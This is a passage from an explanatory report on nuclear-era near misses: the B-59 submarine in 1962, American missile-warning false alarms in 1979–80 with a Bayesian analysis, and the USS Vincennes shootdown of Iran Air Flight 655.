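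The Americans could not have known what Savitsky ordered, however, and the Soviet evidence on that point is weak. In Leonenko's account, only Savitsky, Arkhipov and the signalman were on the bridge. Savitsky left no testimony, and Arkhipov described the dive order as something that could have happened but did not. Leonenko was below, where he said the gunfire drowned out speech, so he may have misheard the order or pieced it together afterwards. Komarov, who is hostile to the popular story, allows that Savitsky could have given the order in the heat of the moment.

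It is also uncertain whether the aircraft fired guns. Slaughter remembered the crew dropping small incendiary devices to light up the submarine for a camera. Komarov finds it hard to believe that Soviet officers could have mistaken a few of these for 300 shells. Men just blinded by a searchlight could not easily have told the difference, which mattered a great deal because their orders allowed them to respond to an armed attack.

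### What the orders allowed

Arkhipov quoted the written instructions, which permitted conventional weapons on the order of the navy's commander-in-chief "or in case of an armed attack at the submarine." So Savitsky could have fired an ordinary torpedo on his own authority if he judged that the aircraft was attacking. Arkhipov quoted no such exception for the nuclear torpedo. According to Shumkov, only the defense minister could order its use. A captain would receive the order by radio, and the political officer would check the decoded text before anyone fired.

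The National Security Archive gives a different version, in which the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and broke open the hull. Komarov dismisses this, calling any such right an American invention. But nobody reports a hole in B-59's hull, so Savitsky lacked the authority to fire the nuclear torpedo under either version.

Komarov argues that the strict rules put a nuclear launch out of the question, and adds that no Soviet captain is known to have broken them. His own book weakens that argument by describing an unauthorized shot on the same day. On the morning of 27 October, a Soviet air-defense unit in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft without an order from Moscow, killing the pilot. The unit fired a conventional missile rather than a nuclear weapon, but the shootdown shows that Soviet officers in that crisis sometimes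 fired without waiting for permission.

### Did three officers have to agree?

Many retellings say that B-59 could not fire its nuclear torpedo unless three officers agreed, and that Arkhipov alone voted no. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* refers to the three men's "votes." In the more elaborate version in The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), Maslennikov agreed to the launch, and his and Savitsky's consent would normally have been enough, but Arkhipov's was also required because he was aboard.

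The testimony gives this rule little support. Orlov wrote that Savitsky consulted the other two before surfacing, but he did not say that the captain needed their agreement or that anybody voted. The clause Arkhipov quoted concerns orders from above and armed attack. In Shumkov's account, the political officer's role was to check that a message from Moscow had been decoded correctly. The oral instructions, as the National Security Archive describes them, do not include a vote either. Storytellers may have combined the consultation Orlov described and the political officer's check into a formal rule.

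If Leonenko and Ketov are right, Arkhipov did not need a vote, because he cancelled a dive before anyone had begun to ready the nuclear torpedo.

### How close was a launch?

Firing a torpedo required further steps after the order to ready a tube. Leonenko's men prepared the stern tubes and then waited for another command before flooding them, and a captain would still have had to choose a target and give the order to shoot. For the nuclear torpedo, Savitsky would also have needed the cooperation of the officer responsible for it. On B-130, the officer in that role reportedly objected.

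The dive may have been the greater danger. On the surface, the officers could see the lamp and that the aircraft was missing them. Underwater, they would have lost both pieces of evidence, and a captain who believed he was at war would have heard destroyers overhead and perhaps more explosions. Savitsky might have calmed down underwater, as he did in Orlov's story, but he would have had far less reason to.

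Burr and Blanton think the United States would have answered a nuclear torpedo with nuclear weapons, and American aircraft carriers in the area had nuclear depth charges aboard. Kennedy did not retaliate for the U-2 shootdown, although his military chiefs wanted to attack Cuba. But a nuclear explosion among American warships would have been much harder to leave unanswered. Komarov expects even a conventional torpedo would have drawn an armed response if it had sunk a destroyer, and Savitsky had at least an arguable right to fire one.

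Orlov thought an accident was more likely than an unauthorized launch, because the men were exhausted and the machinery was failing. An officer who can refuse an order offers little protection against an accidental launch. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that faulty equipment and unreliable communications might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once during the crisis.

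### What a second person's consent is worth

Requiring several people to consent gives each of them a veto. Suppose three officers must agree before a submarine fires, and that during a false alarm each would wrongly agree one time in ten. If they judge independently, all three will wrongly agree only one time in a thousand. But requiring unanimity also makes wrong refusals more likely. If each officer would wrongly refuse one time in ten during a real attack, at least one of them would block a justified shot about 27 percent of the time.

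The officers on B-59 could not have judged independently, because they had breathed the same air and heard the same explosions, and none of them had news from Moscow. When the same conditions push three people toward the same mistake, the chance that all of them make it can stay close to one in ten. In Leonenko's and Ketov's accounts, Arkhipov had an advantage because he was still looking at the American ships while Savitsky was trying to get below. He had independent evidence from the lamp, which an equally calm officer in the control room would not have had.

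Arkhipov's standing also mattered. He was Savitsky's equal in rank and held a senior post in the brigade, so he could cancel the captain's dive. A petty officer named Kalita had objected to an earlier order without success. Before B-59 surfaced, Leonenko told the men to ready the stern torpedoes, and Kalita answered that this would mean war and that they ought to be at home, where their brides were waiting. Leonenko swore at the men and they did as he said.

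Arkhipov was aboard only because the brigade's staff had split up among the submarines. Komarov writes that Aleksei Dubivko, whose submarine B-36 the Americans also forced to the surface, sailed without a senior officer because the navy considered him one of its most capable commanders.

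## How often do nuclear warning systems raise false alarms, and what catches them?

In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American duty officers conferred about twice a week over something on their screens that might have been a missile attack on North America, though none was. They could usually rule out an attack by comparing sensors over an open telephone line, and nobody had to override a machine or disobey a superior to do it. Petrov was in a much worse position than most officers who have faced an alarm, because he had almost nothing to check his against.

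### Three levels of telephone conference

Four American command posts assessed missile warnings: NORAD's inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, the Pentagon's, the Pentagon's backup in Maryland, and the Nebraska post of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the posts conferred. The two senators had investigated the system for the Senate Armed Services Committee after false alarms in June 1980.

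The lowest level was the missile display conference, a call among the duty officers at the four posts. As the Pentagon started the call, NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. The call ended once NORAD's commander had judged whether the data showed a threat.

A threat that seemed possible led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It also started early steps to protect the forces, such as preparing flying command posts for takeoff. Only the third level, a missile attack conference, would bring in the President. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over eighteen months.

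| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Nobody had convened a missile attack conference before 1979. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. That is probably a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, says officers handled the alarm at a lower level.

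The routine conferences all began with either a signal that a sensor had picked up or a change to the sensors themselves. NORAD told the senators that computers and communications equipment also sent out false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of this before June 1980. The best statistics therefore leave out these errors, which caused the two most serious American alarms of the period.

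The Center for Defense Information, an American research group, later counted 20,784 false indications from 1977 through 1984, more than 5 percent of them serious enough to need a second look. That is about 130 second looks a year, close to the senators' rate for early 1980. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), then head of the GAO, told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the 1979 and 1980 alarms but that "false events have not stopped." Much more recently, a Russian missile exercise set off an attack alarm at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, according to Global Zero's *Nuclear False Alarms*.

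### Heat and radar

Hart and Goldwater call the American pairing of heat-sensing satellites with radars a "fundamental and critical design feature." The pairing matters because different things fool the two sensors. Sunlight on clouds can fool a satellite, as it probably did in Petrov's case, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Space debris can look like a warhead to a radar, but there is no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

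The United States had no such satellites operating on 5 October 1960, when a new warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon. The radar reported dozens of missiles, and NORAD went to its highest alert level, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Officers soon recognized the report as false without a second kind of sensor to help them.

A second sensor of the same kind can also help catch a false alarm. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told Brzezinski about the resulting call in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). Odom had wondered how to use "the remaining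 four or five minutes." The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing Brzezinski and the defense secretary onto the line, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

Hart and Goldwater attribute that alarm to a falling rocket body. But two days after it, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling object look less probable, and that the software should have been able to tell one from a missile. The duty officer had been right to discount the warning, even though no one knew what had caused it.

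Checking radar against a heat sensor would have helped less in January 1995, because the rocket was real and the heat sensor would have confirmed the launch. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights, but Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice, which would have explained the rocket, had not reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia.

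### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a mass Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The National Security Archive puts the number of simulated missiles at 1,400. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, and the system automatically sent the warning to other command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

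Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions that would have been impossible in a real attack, according to a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, which accompanies Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches to match the display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them showed none. The officers could see this because some sensors sent data directly to each command post as well as to NORAD's computers.

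The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference anyway, and according to Brown, it found the attack was false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. In that time, ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada, and the President's emergency command plane took off without him.

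Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019), who heads the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on "full alert," and *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, says that the United States began "retaliation measures." Brown, writing secretly to President Carter within two weeks of the incident, said that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He had a reason to play the incident down, but he admitted that the fighters and the command plane had taken off. His early, secret account is more credible than the later ones, although Gulf News cites a New York Times report that missile bases went on a low-level alert.

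Newspapers reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape, and many accounts still say so. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the software was testing NORAD's computers when its simulated attack somehow crossed into the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

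NORAD then forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned. It also built a separate test center, which GAO says cost $16 million. But before the center opened, test data went out as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both incidents. On 5 March a radar site's computer mistook a simulated target for a real one. The next day an operator in Australia, following an incorrect order, put a switch in the wrong position. This time everyone on the network had known about the test for 72 hours and was already on a shared voice line, so they learned of the error immediately. No forces reacted.

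### June 1980: a string of twos

On 28 May 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the backup center in Maryland showed 9,000. The false numbers vanished too quickly for anyone to act on them, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

Missile counts appeared again on Strategic Air Command's screen at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, showing two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the command's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After the display cleared, the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard.

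*False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Secretary of Defense Brown to Carter, gives the rest of the sequence. Six minutes after the first false reading, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles. At twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and its duty officer called a missile display conference. Shortly afterwards the Pentagon's screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

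By then, according to Hart and Goldwater, every command post was convinced that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of an attack, and the data showed different attacks at different posts. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless raised the call to a threat assessment conference, which the senators describe as a way of ending the incident and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. That seems an odd choice, because the conference had its own checklist, and as part of it the Pacific Command's flying command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, and Strategic Air Command stood its crews down a minute later.

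The alarm of 3 June 1980 is the likelier source of a famous story about Brzezinski. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, called back to report 2,200, and then called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski would have telephoned Carter. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The June alarm matches the hour in Gates's story and produced similar missile numbers, and Odom wrote that he monitored that night's conference call.

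NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. Displays showed 2,000 missiles at Strategic Air Command, 6 at the Pentagon and 2,020 at the Maryland center. Bomber crews started their engines again, even though everyone now knew the system was producing false numbers. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, but Strategic Air Command stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the first reading.

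Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. To check that its communication lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a blank attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was in the equipment that prepared these messages, and when it failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and stayed normal, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other posts. But random twos do not obviously explain displays of 9,000 or 6 missiles, and Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again.

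The most useful repairs changed what people could see and what they had to do. NORAD replaced the blank attack messages with ordinary test messages and added a display of everything it sent out. Strategic Air Command had previously told its duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of attack, so the default response to an erroneous number was to start the engines. Under the new rule, the officer first had to compare NORAD's figures with the data coming directly from the sensors under most conditions.

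### How likely is an attack, given an alarm?

Bayes' rule shows why officers were right to doubt these warnings, and when they might be wrong to. To find the odds of an attack after a new piece of evidence, the rule takes the odds before it, multiplies them by how likely the evidence would be in a real attack, and divides by how likely it would be without one.

If the chance of a nuclear attack on a quiet day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 270 years, and a real attack would certainly produce an alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, then such an alarm raises the chance of an attack to only about 1 in 730. The senators recorded four of these alarms in 547 days without an attack, so the chance of one on a peaceful day was about 0.0073. The alarm is therefore about 137 times (1 / 0.0073) as likely on a day with an attack as on a peaceful day, and it raises the chance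 of an attack by about the same factor.

If the screen shows only five missiles, as Petrov's did, the chance of an attack drops to about 1 in 37,000. This assumes that one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, and that half of false alarms would show a small number, because two of the four recorded alarms, those of October 1979 and March 1980, involved a handful at most. The ratio is then 0.01 divided by 0.5, or 1 in 50.

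Finally, suppose radar has had enough time to detect warheads and has detected none. If radar would miss one real attack in 100 and correctly show nothing in 99 of 100 false alarms, the chance of an attack is then about 1 in 3.6 million. An empty screen does not change the chance of an attack before radar could detect warheads, which was Petrov's difficulty.

In a crisis, the chance of an attack is higher even before any alarm. The last column of the table shows the result if that chance is 1 in 100 on a given day and everything else stays the same.

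| Evidence so far | Quiet day | Crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm yet (assumed) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| A serious alarm | 1 in 730 | 58 percent |
| Only five missiles | 1 in 37,000 | 2.7 percent |
| No warheads on radar when there should be | 1 in 3.6 million | 1 in 3,600 |

An alarm that a sensible officer would dismiss on a quiet day is more likely true than false on the crisis day. If the screen showed hundreds of missiles, as in November 1979, instead of five, the chance of an attack on the crisis day would be 73 percent before the radar evidence came in. An empty radar screen would then lower it to 2.7 percent. In that case the radar provides nearly all the evidence that the alarm is false, and leaders who acted before the radar data arrived would not have it.

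The assumption about five missiles is the weakest. An officer who expected the enemy to open with a small strike on command posts might think one attack in four would begin that way, which would raise the third figure for the crisis day from 2.7 to 41 percent. False alarms might also be more common in a crisis, when more forces are moving, which would lower the figures. The false-alarm rate is also American, so it is only a proxy for the rate a Soviet officer should have assumed.

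At the senators' rate, a two-week crisis would have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one alarm serious enough to reach a threat assessment conference. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models in much more detail how misread alarms could start a war between the United States and Russia. It treats alarms as random events with a steady average rate, and uses fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that must combine to cause an accident. In their appendix, Barrett and colleagues note that historical information on how often such crises occur and how long they last is limited. Any estimate of the yearly risk is sensitive to both, and false-alarm records don't provide either.

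### Near misses or a system that worked?

Hart and Goldwater found that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. They found that machines had produced false information, but people had assessed it correctly and nothing irrevocable had happened. They thought starting the bombers' engines had been prudent, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. Senior leaders, they said, would have had to make many more decisions before an attack. Peter Huessy, an advocate of land-based missiles, cites their findings in Warrior Maven to argue that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated."

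After the first set of alarms, in November 1979, Brown found the system fundamentally sound, with a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes." The following June he told Carter that the new alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious," but he still trusted the human safeguards. GAO was more concerned. Its 1981 report said the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis," and Bowsher later said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions."

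Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, thinks the optimists learned the wrong lesson. He draws on normal accident theory, which *Machine Failing* summarizes. According to this theory, small faults in a system with many interacting parts combine in ways nobody predicted, and if the parts are also tightly linked, the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong. Accidents are therefore unavoidable in the long run. The rival school studies "high reliability organizations," such as the crews of American nuclear aircraft carriers, and holds that experienced staff and a habit of learning from failure can keep dangerous technology safe.

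According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, Sagan argues that the same alarms could have been far more dangerous in other circumstances, such as during Soviet missile tests or a political confrontation. He also thinks officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the design of the command system, and so persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

The events of 1980 give him a good deal of support. The blank attack messages were meant to make the system more reliable, but they made it possible for a broken chip to produce a false warning of attack. The first repair after 3 June did not prevent the second alarm. A false alarm also nearly coincided with Soviet tests. In mid-March, little more than a week after the Australian switch error, Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat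 Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the possible impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the switch error had happened during that exercise, simulated missiles would have appeared on the screens while the satellites were detecting real ones.

But Sagan's argument is about what might have happened, so it doesn't show that the senators were wrong about what actually happened. In each of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, several officers in different places had evidence against an attack within minutes, and the question never reached the President. One careless officer probably wouldn't have changed that. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough in November 1979 for officers to be skeptical from the start. The calculation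 above suggests that this helped a great deal, though even in a crisis, the fact that satellites and radars detected no missiles would have been strong evidence against an attack.

The American precautions, such as starting bomber engines and sending up a command plane, may have been more dangerous than the false numbers. A Soviet officer who detected either would have been seeing real activity, and checking a second sensor would only have confirmed it. When journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether this could set off a chain reaction, an unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Bruce Blair argued that the older American safeguard of waiting for confirmation had weakened once the war plans of the late 1970s included an option to launch while under attack.

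Frequent false alarms also make a wrong refusal more likely. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained in 1979 of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me," and Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater noted an "air of confusion" at the command posts on 3 June, after the officers had decided the data were false. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if an enemy had first fed stray data into the system.

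## Why did USS Vincennes shoot down a climbing airliner in 1988?

USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 because its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told their captain that it was descending toward the ship. All 290 people aboard died. Throughout the flight, the cruiser's Aegis system had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with an IFF code of the kind airliners use. In the American missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, people caught false reports of attack from computers. Explanations of how the Vincennes crew went wrong despite having correct data still conflict.

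### A gunfight under an airway

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked ships in the Persian Gulf, where American warships had been escorting Kuwaiti tankers since 1987. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airport its air force shared with civilian airlines. American commanders warned their ships to expect trouble around the Fourth of July. According to *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), the report by the admiral who investigated the shootdown, Vincennes had arrived in May and had never been in combat.

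On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at a helicopter from Vincennes. Captain Will Rogers took the cruiser toward them with a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, and both ships opened fire at 10:13 local time. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, on a route to Dubai that passed close to the fight. The control tower had not told the pilots about the fighting.

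Rogers commanded from the combat information center, a room full of consoles and large screens. He thought the gunboats were the more urgent danger, so he kept his own screen on them and relied on the air adviser seated to his left to follow the aircraft. He practiced "command by negation," under which subordinates act unless the captain overrules them. Missiles were an exception. Only Rogers or his tactical action officer could authorize a launch, so the airliner would fly on unless one of them did.

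### Seven minutes

Investigators reconstructed the flight from the Aegis data tapes, radio recordings and testimony. Distances in the table are in nautical miles from Vincennes.

| Time | Aegis data | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Aegis detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule and finds no match |
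| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Vincennes broadcasts its first warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor reports a possible F-14, and one of the ship's two main guns jams |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air adviser gets permission to fire at 20 miles, and another officer calls out a possible airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire, and some of the crew think the aircraft is descending |
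| 10:23 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | USS Sides, another American ship, broadcasts the last warning on the civilian distress channel |
| 10:24:05 | about 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first of two missiles hits |

The first label came from a standing order to treat everything that took off from Iran as an assumed enemy. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the report that even without the F-14 identification, the aircraft would have kept this label and Rogers would have had to treat it much the same way. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, said he would have the order corrected.

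The crew identified Flight 655 as an F-14 because the identification supervisor attributed another aircraft's IFF reply to it. Flight 655 transmitted only in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. The supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His console picked up replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft approached. Fogarty found that the supervisor had left it set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried it to the ship. Another operator then put an F-14 tag on the large screens in front of the captain.

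Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited because his ship had picked up no radar signals from the supposed fighter. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks. An Iranian aircraft carrying Maverick missiles could fire from as far as 13 miles away, and the ship's defenses became less effective inside 10 miles. Rogers had known of the contact for less than four minutes, and Crist estimated that he really had less than one minute to decide.

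### How a climb became a descent

Nobody had recorded the voice circuit on which the crew reported the aircraft's altitude, so the investigators had to compare the data tapes with what people remembered, and the two disagreed. The reports that the aircraft was descending came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer. He kept interrupting the circuit, eventually yelling, to keep his superiors from "forgetting about the guy coming in."

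Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain the reports. With their advice, he concluded that the coordinator might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment." On this account, once the coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, he expected a descent and, under stress, reported one although his console displayed a climb. But the specialists arrived after the hearings ended, and their diagnosis does not explain the particular numbers that people remembered.

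Fogarty also suggested a simpler mistake. The coordinator had begun calling out the aircraft's range at every opportunity, and his listeners might have taken the falling range for a falling altitude. The coordinator might also have mixed up the two numbers on his own display. They were easy to confuse because the airliner was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles away. Crist wrote that the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate a listener would infer if he heard miles as thousands of feet. That match makes the mistake more plausible than the report's brief mention of it suggests.

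A third explanation involves an actual descending aircraft. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis by an Air Force captain, draws on interviews with Rogers to argue that the crew mixed up two track numbers:

1. Vincennes gave the airliner track number 4474 and shared it over Link 11, a radio network that combines the tracks of several ships.

2. Sides had detected the same aircraft and reported it as 4131. Aegis recognized that the two tracks were one aircraft and kept 4131, without alerting the operators to the change.

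3. Another American ship gave the now unused number 4474 to an A-6, a US Navy attack aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. A British warship, HMS Manchester, then passed that track on to Vincennes.

4. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number and reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

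The data tapes support part of this. At 10:22 somebody on Vincennes looked up track 4474 for five seconds and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the approaching "F-14" flying at 445 and 450 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots, so their figures fit the A-6 much better. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up on the network only in the sense that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. The thesis is about the reuse of 4474, which Fogarty's timeline records.

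The rest of the argument is weaker. The A-6's descent and the captain's question both come from Rogers, who had an obvious interest in an explanation that did not blame his crew's nerves. Dotterway also plotted 18 altitudes that crew members remembered and found only a loose downward trend. The trend became strong after she removed the points close to the airliner's true altitude and two others that seemed out of place. But most of the remaining points were from late in the flight and far too low, so a downward line was almost guaranteed.

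The timing is also a problem. Aegis dropped the A-6's track forty seconds after the operator looked at it, before the coordinator's final reports, so those reports cannot have come from a fresh look at the A-6. Fogarty thought the altitudes Rogers heard were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, which would put the first wrong report after the supposed mix-up. The A-6's data could still have suggested a fast, descending aircraft, and the falling range numbers could then have seemed to confirm it.

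Mistaken memories made the evidence less reliable. Several people remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and the ship reported this figure to its superiors. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but only about half a minute after the first missile hit, as it fell toward the sea. Crowe initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

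Aegis's altitude display makes all three explanations easier to believe. The large screens showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its current altitude, which appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console. Nothing indicated whether that number was rising or falling, so an operator in the middle of a gunfight had to remember an earlier number and compare it with the new one. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had worked on Aegis, had asked for an indicator of climb or descent. Jeffrey Ding's study *Machine Failing* blames many military accidents on software developed with too little feedback from its users, and it treats this as an example. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended examining a way to display "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

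Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crowe thought the altitude report was probably not decisive, because the aircraft could have attacked from its true altitude. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Rogers testified that it was one piece of information among many. He also had the F-14 tag, the unanswered warnings and an aircraft coming straight at him, so he might well have fired without the report of a descent. But a correct report of a steady climb would have given him a reason to wait, and he had already waited once because of the missing radar signals.

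### The people who might have stopped it

The best opportunity to catch the mistake aboard Vincennes came about three minutes before the firing. An officer keeping a timeline of events saw the altitude slowly rising, jumped up and told Rogers and the air adviser that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody asked what he had seen. The report does not record that the officer mentioned the climb, and without that evidence his conclusion was easy to set aside because the contact was already tagged as an F-14 on the screen.

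The air adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he accepted the descent reports because they came from men he had worked with and trusted. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he testified. Crist also faulted the arrangement of the watch. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and left a less experienced one in the post that normally coordinated air defense, which removed a second check on the coordinator's reports. In the last two minutes, the less experienced officer struggled with his console, and a missile operator requested a missile-guidance radar more than 20 times before the officer managed to authorize it.

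The air adviser was also suspicious because he thought the aircraft had veered toward Montgomery after Rogers ordered the crew to point that radar at it. The aircraft could not have been reacting to the radar, because the tapes show that the crew did not assign the radar until after Rogers had turned the firing key.

Vincennes and Sides broadcast nine radio warnings to give the aircraft a chance to identify itself, five on a military distress channel and four on a civilian one. The task force's briefing said commercial aircraft would not answer on the military channel. The civilian warnings addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft, so a pilot might not have realized which one the ship meant. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilots were probably not listening to the distress channel because they were busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers. Vincennes could not easily call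 those controllers because it had only one suitable radio, and retuning it could take an hour.

Silence was therefore weak evidence of an attack. If an attacker would always ignore the warnings, and an airliner in Flight 655's position would miss or ignore them four times in five, silence would increase the odds of an attack by only a quarter. Crowe nevertheless listed the unanswered warnings among the main problems that Rogers could not discount.

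The airline schedule was better evidence because it did not come from the ship's sensors. But it gave a departure time of 9:50, and the identification supervisor decided that an aircraft taking off at 10:17 could not be the same flight. The crew also misread the evidence from the airway. The airliner was inside a 20-mile-wide corridor, about three miles from its center, but the ship's screen showed the corridor as a single line, and Rogers was used to airliners flying along the middle.

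The task force commander in Bahrain could have refused when Vincennes asked for permission to fire. He agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. His data link was not working, so he could judge the request only by what Vincennes told him.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, did have independent evidence. It tracked the airliner with its own radar and IFF equipment, which correctly showed the aircraft climbing and using Mode III. Two of its crew recognized the flight as a regular Iranian one and said they told the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another man recalled people yelling about a commercial aircraft. Rogers later told Dotterway that when an air tracker on Sides tried to get the officer's attention, somebody told the tracker to shut up.

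The captain of Sides, David Carlson, looked at the contact when it was at about 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. His recorded reasons were its path past his ship, the lack of radar signals, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The last reason suggests he may have thought it harmless even if it was a fighter, although he is often credited with recognizing an airliner. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft and did not pass his judgment to Vincennes. He later explained that he had assumed the crew of Vincennes, with their more advanced radar, knew something he did not.

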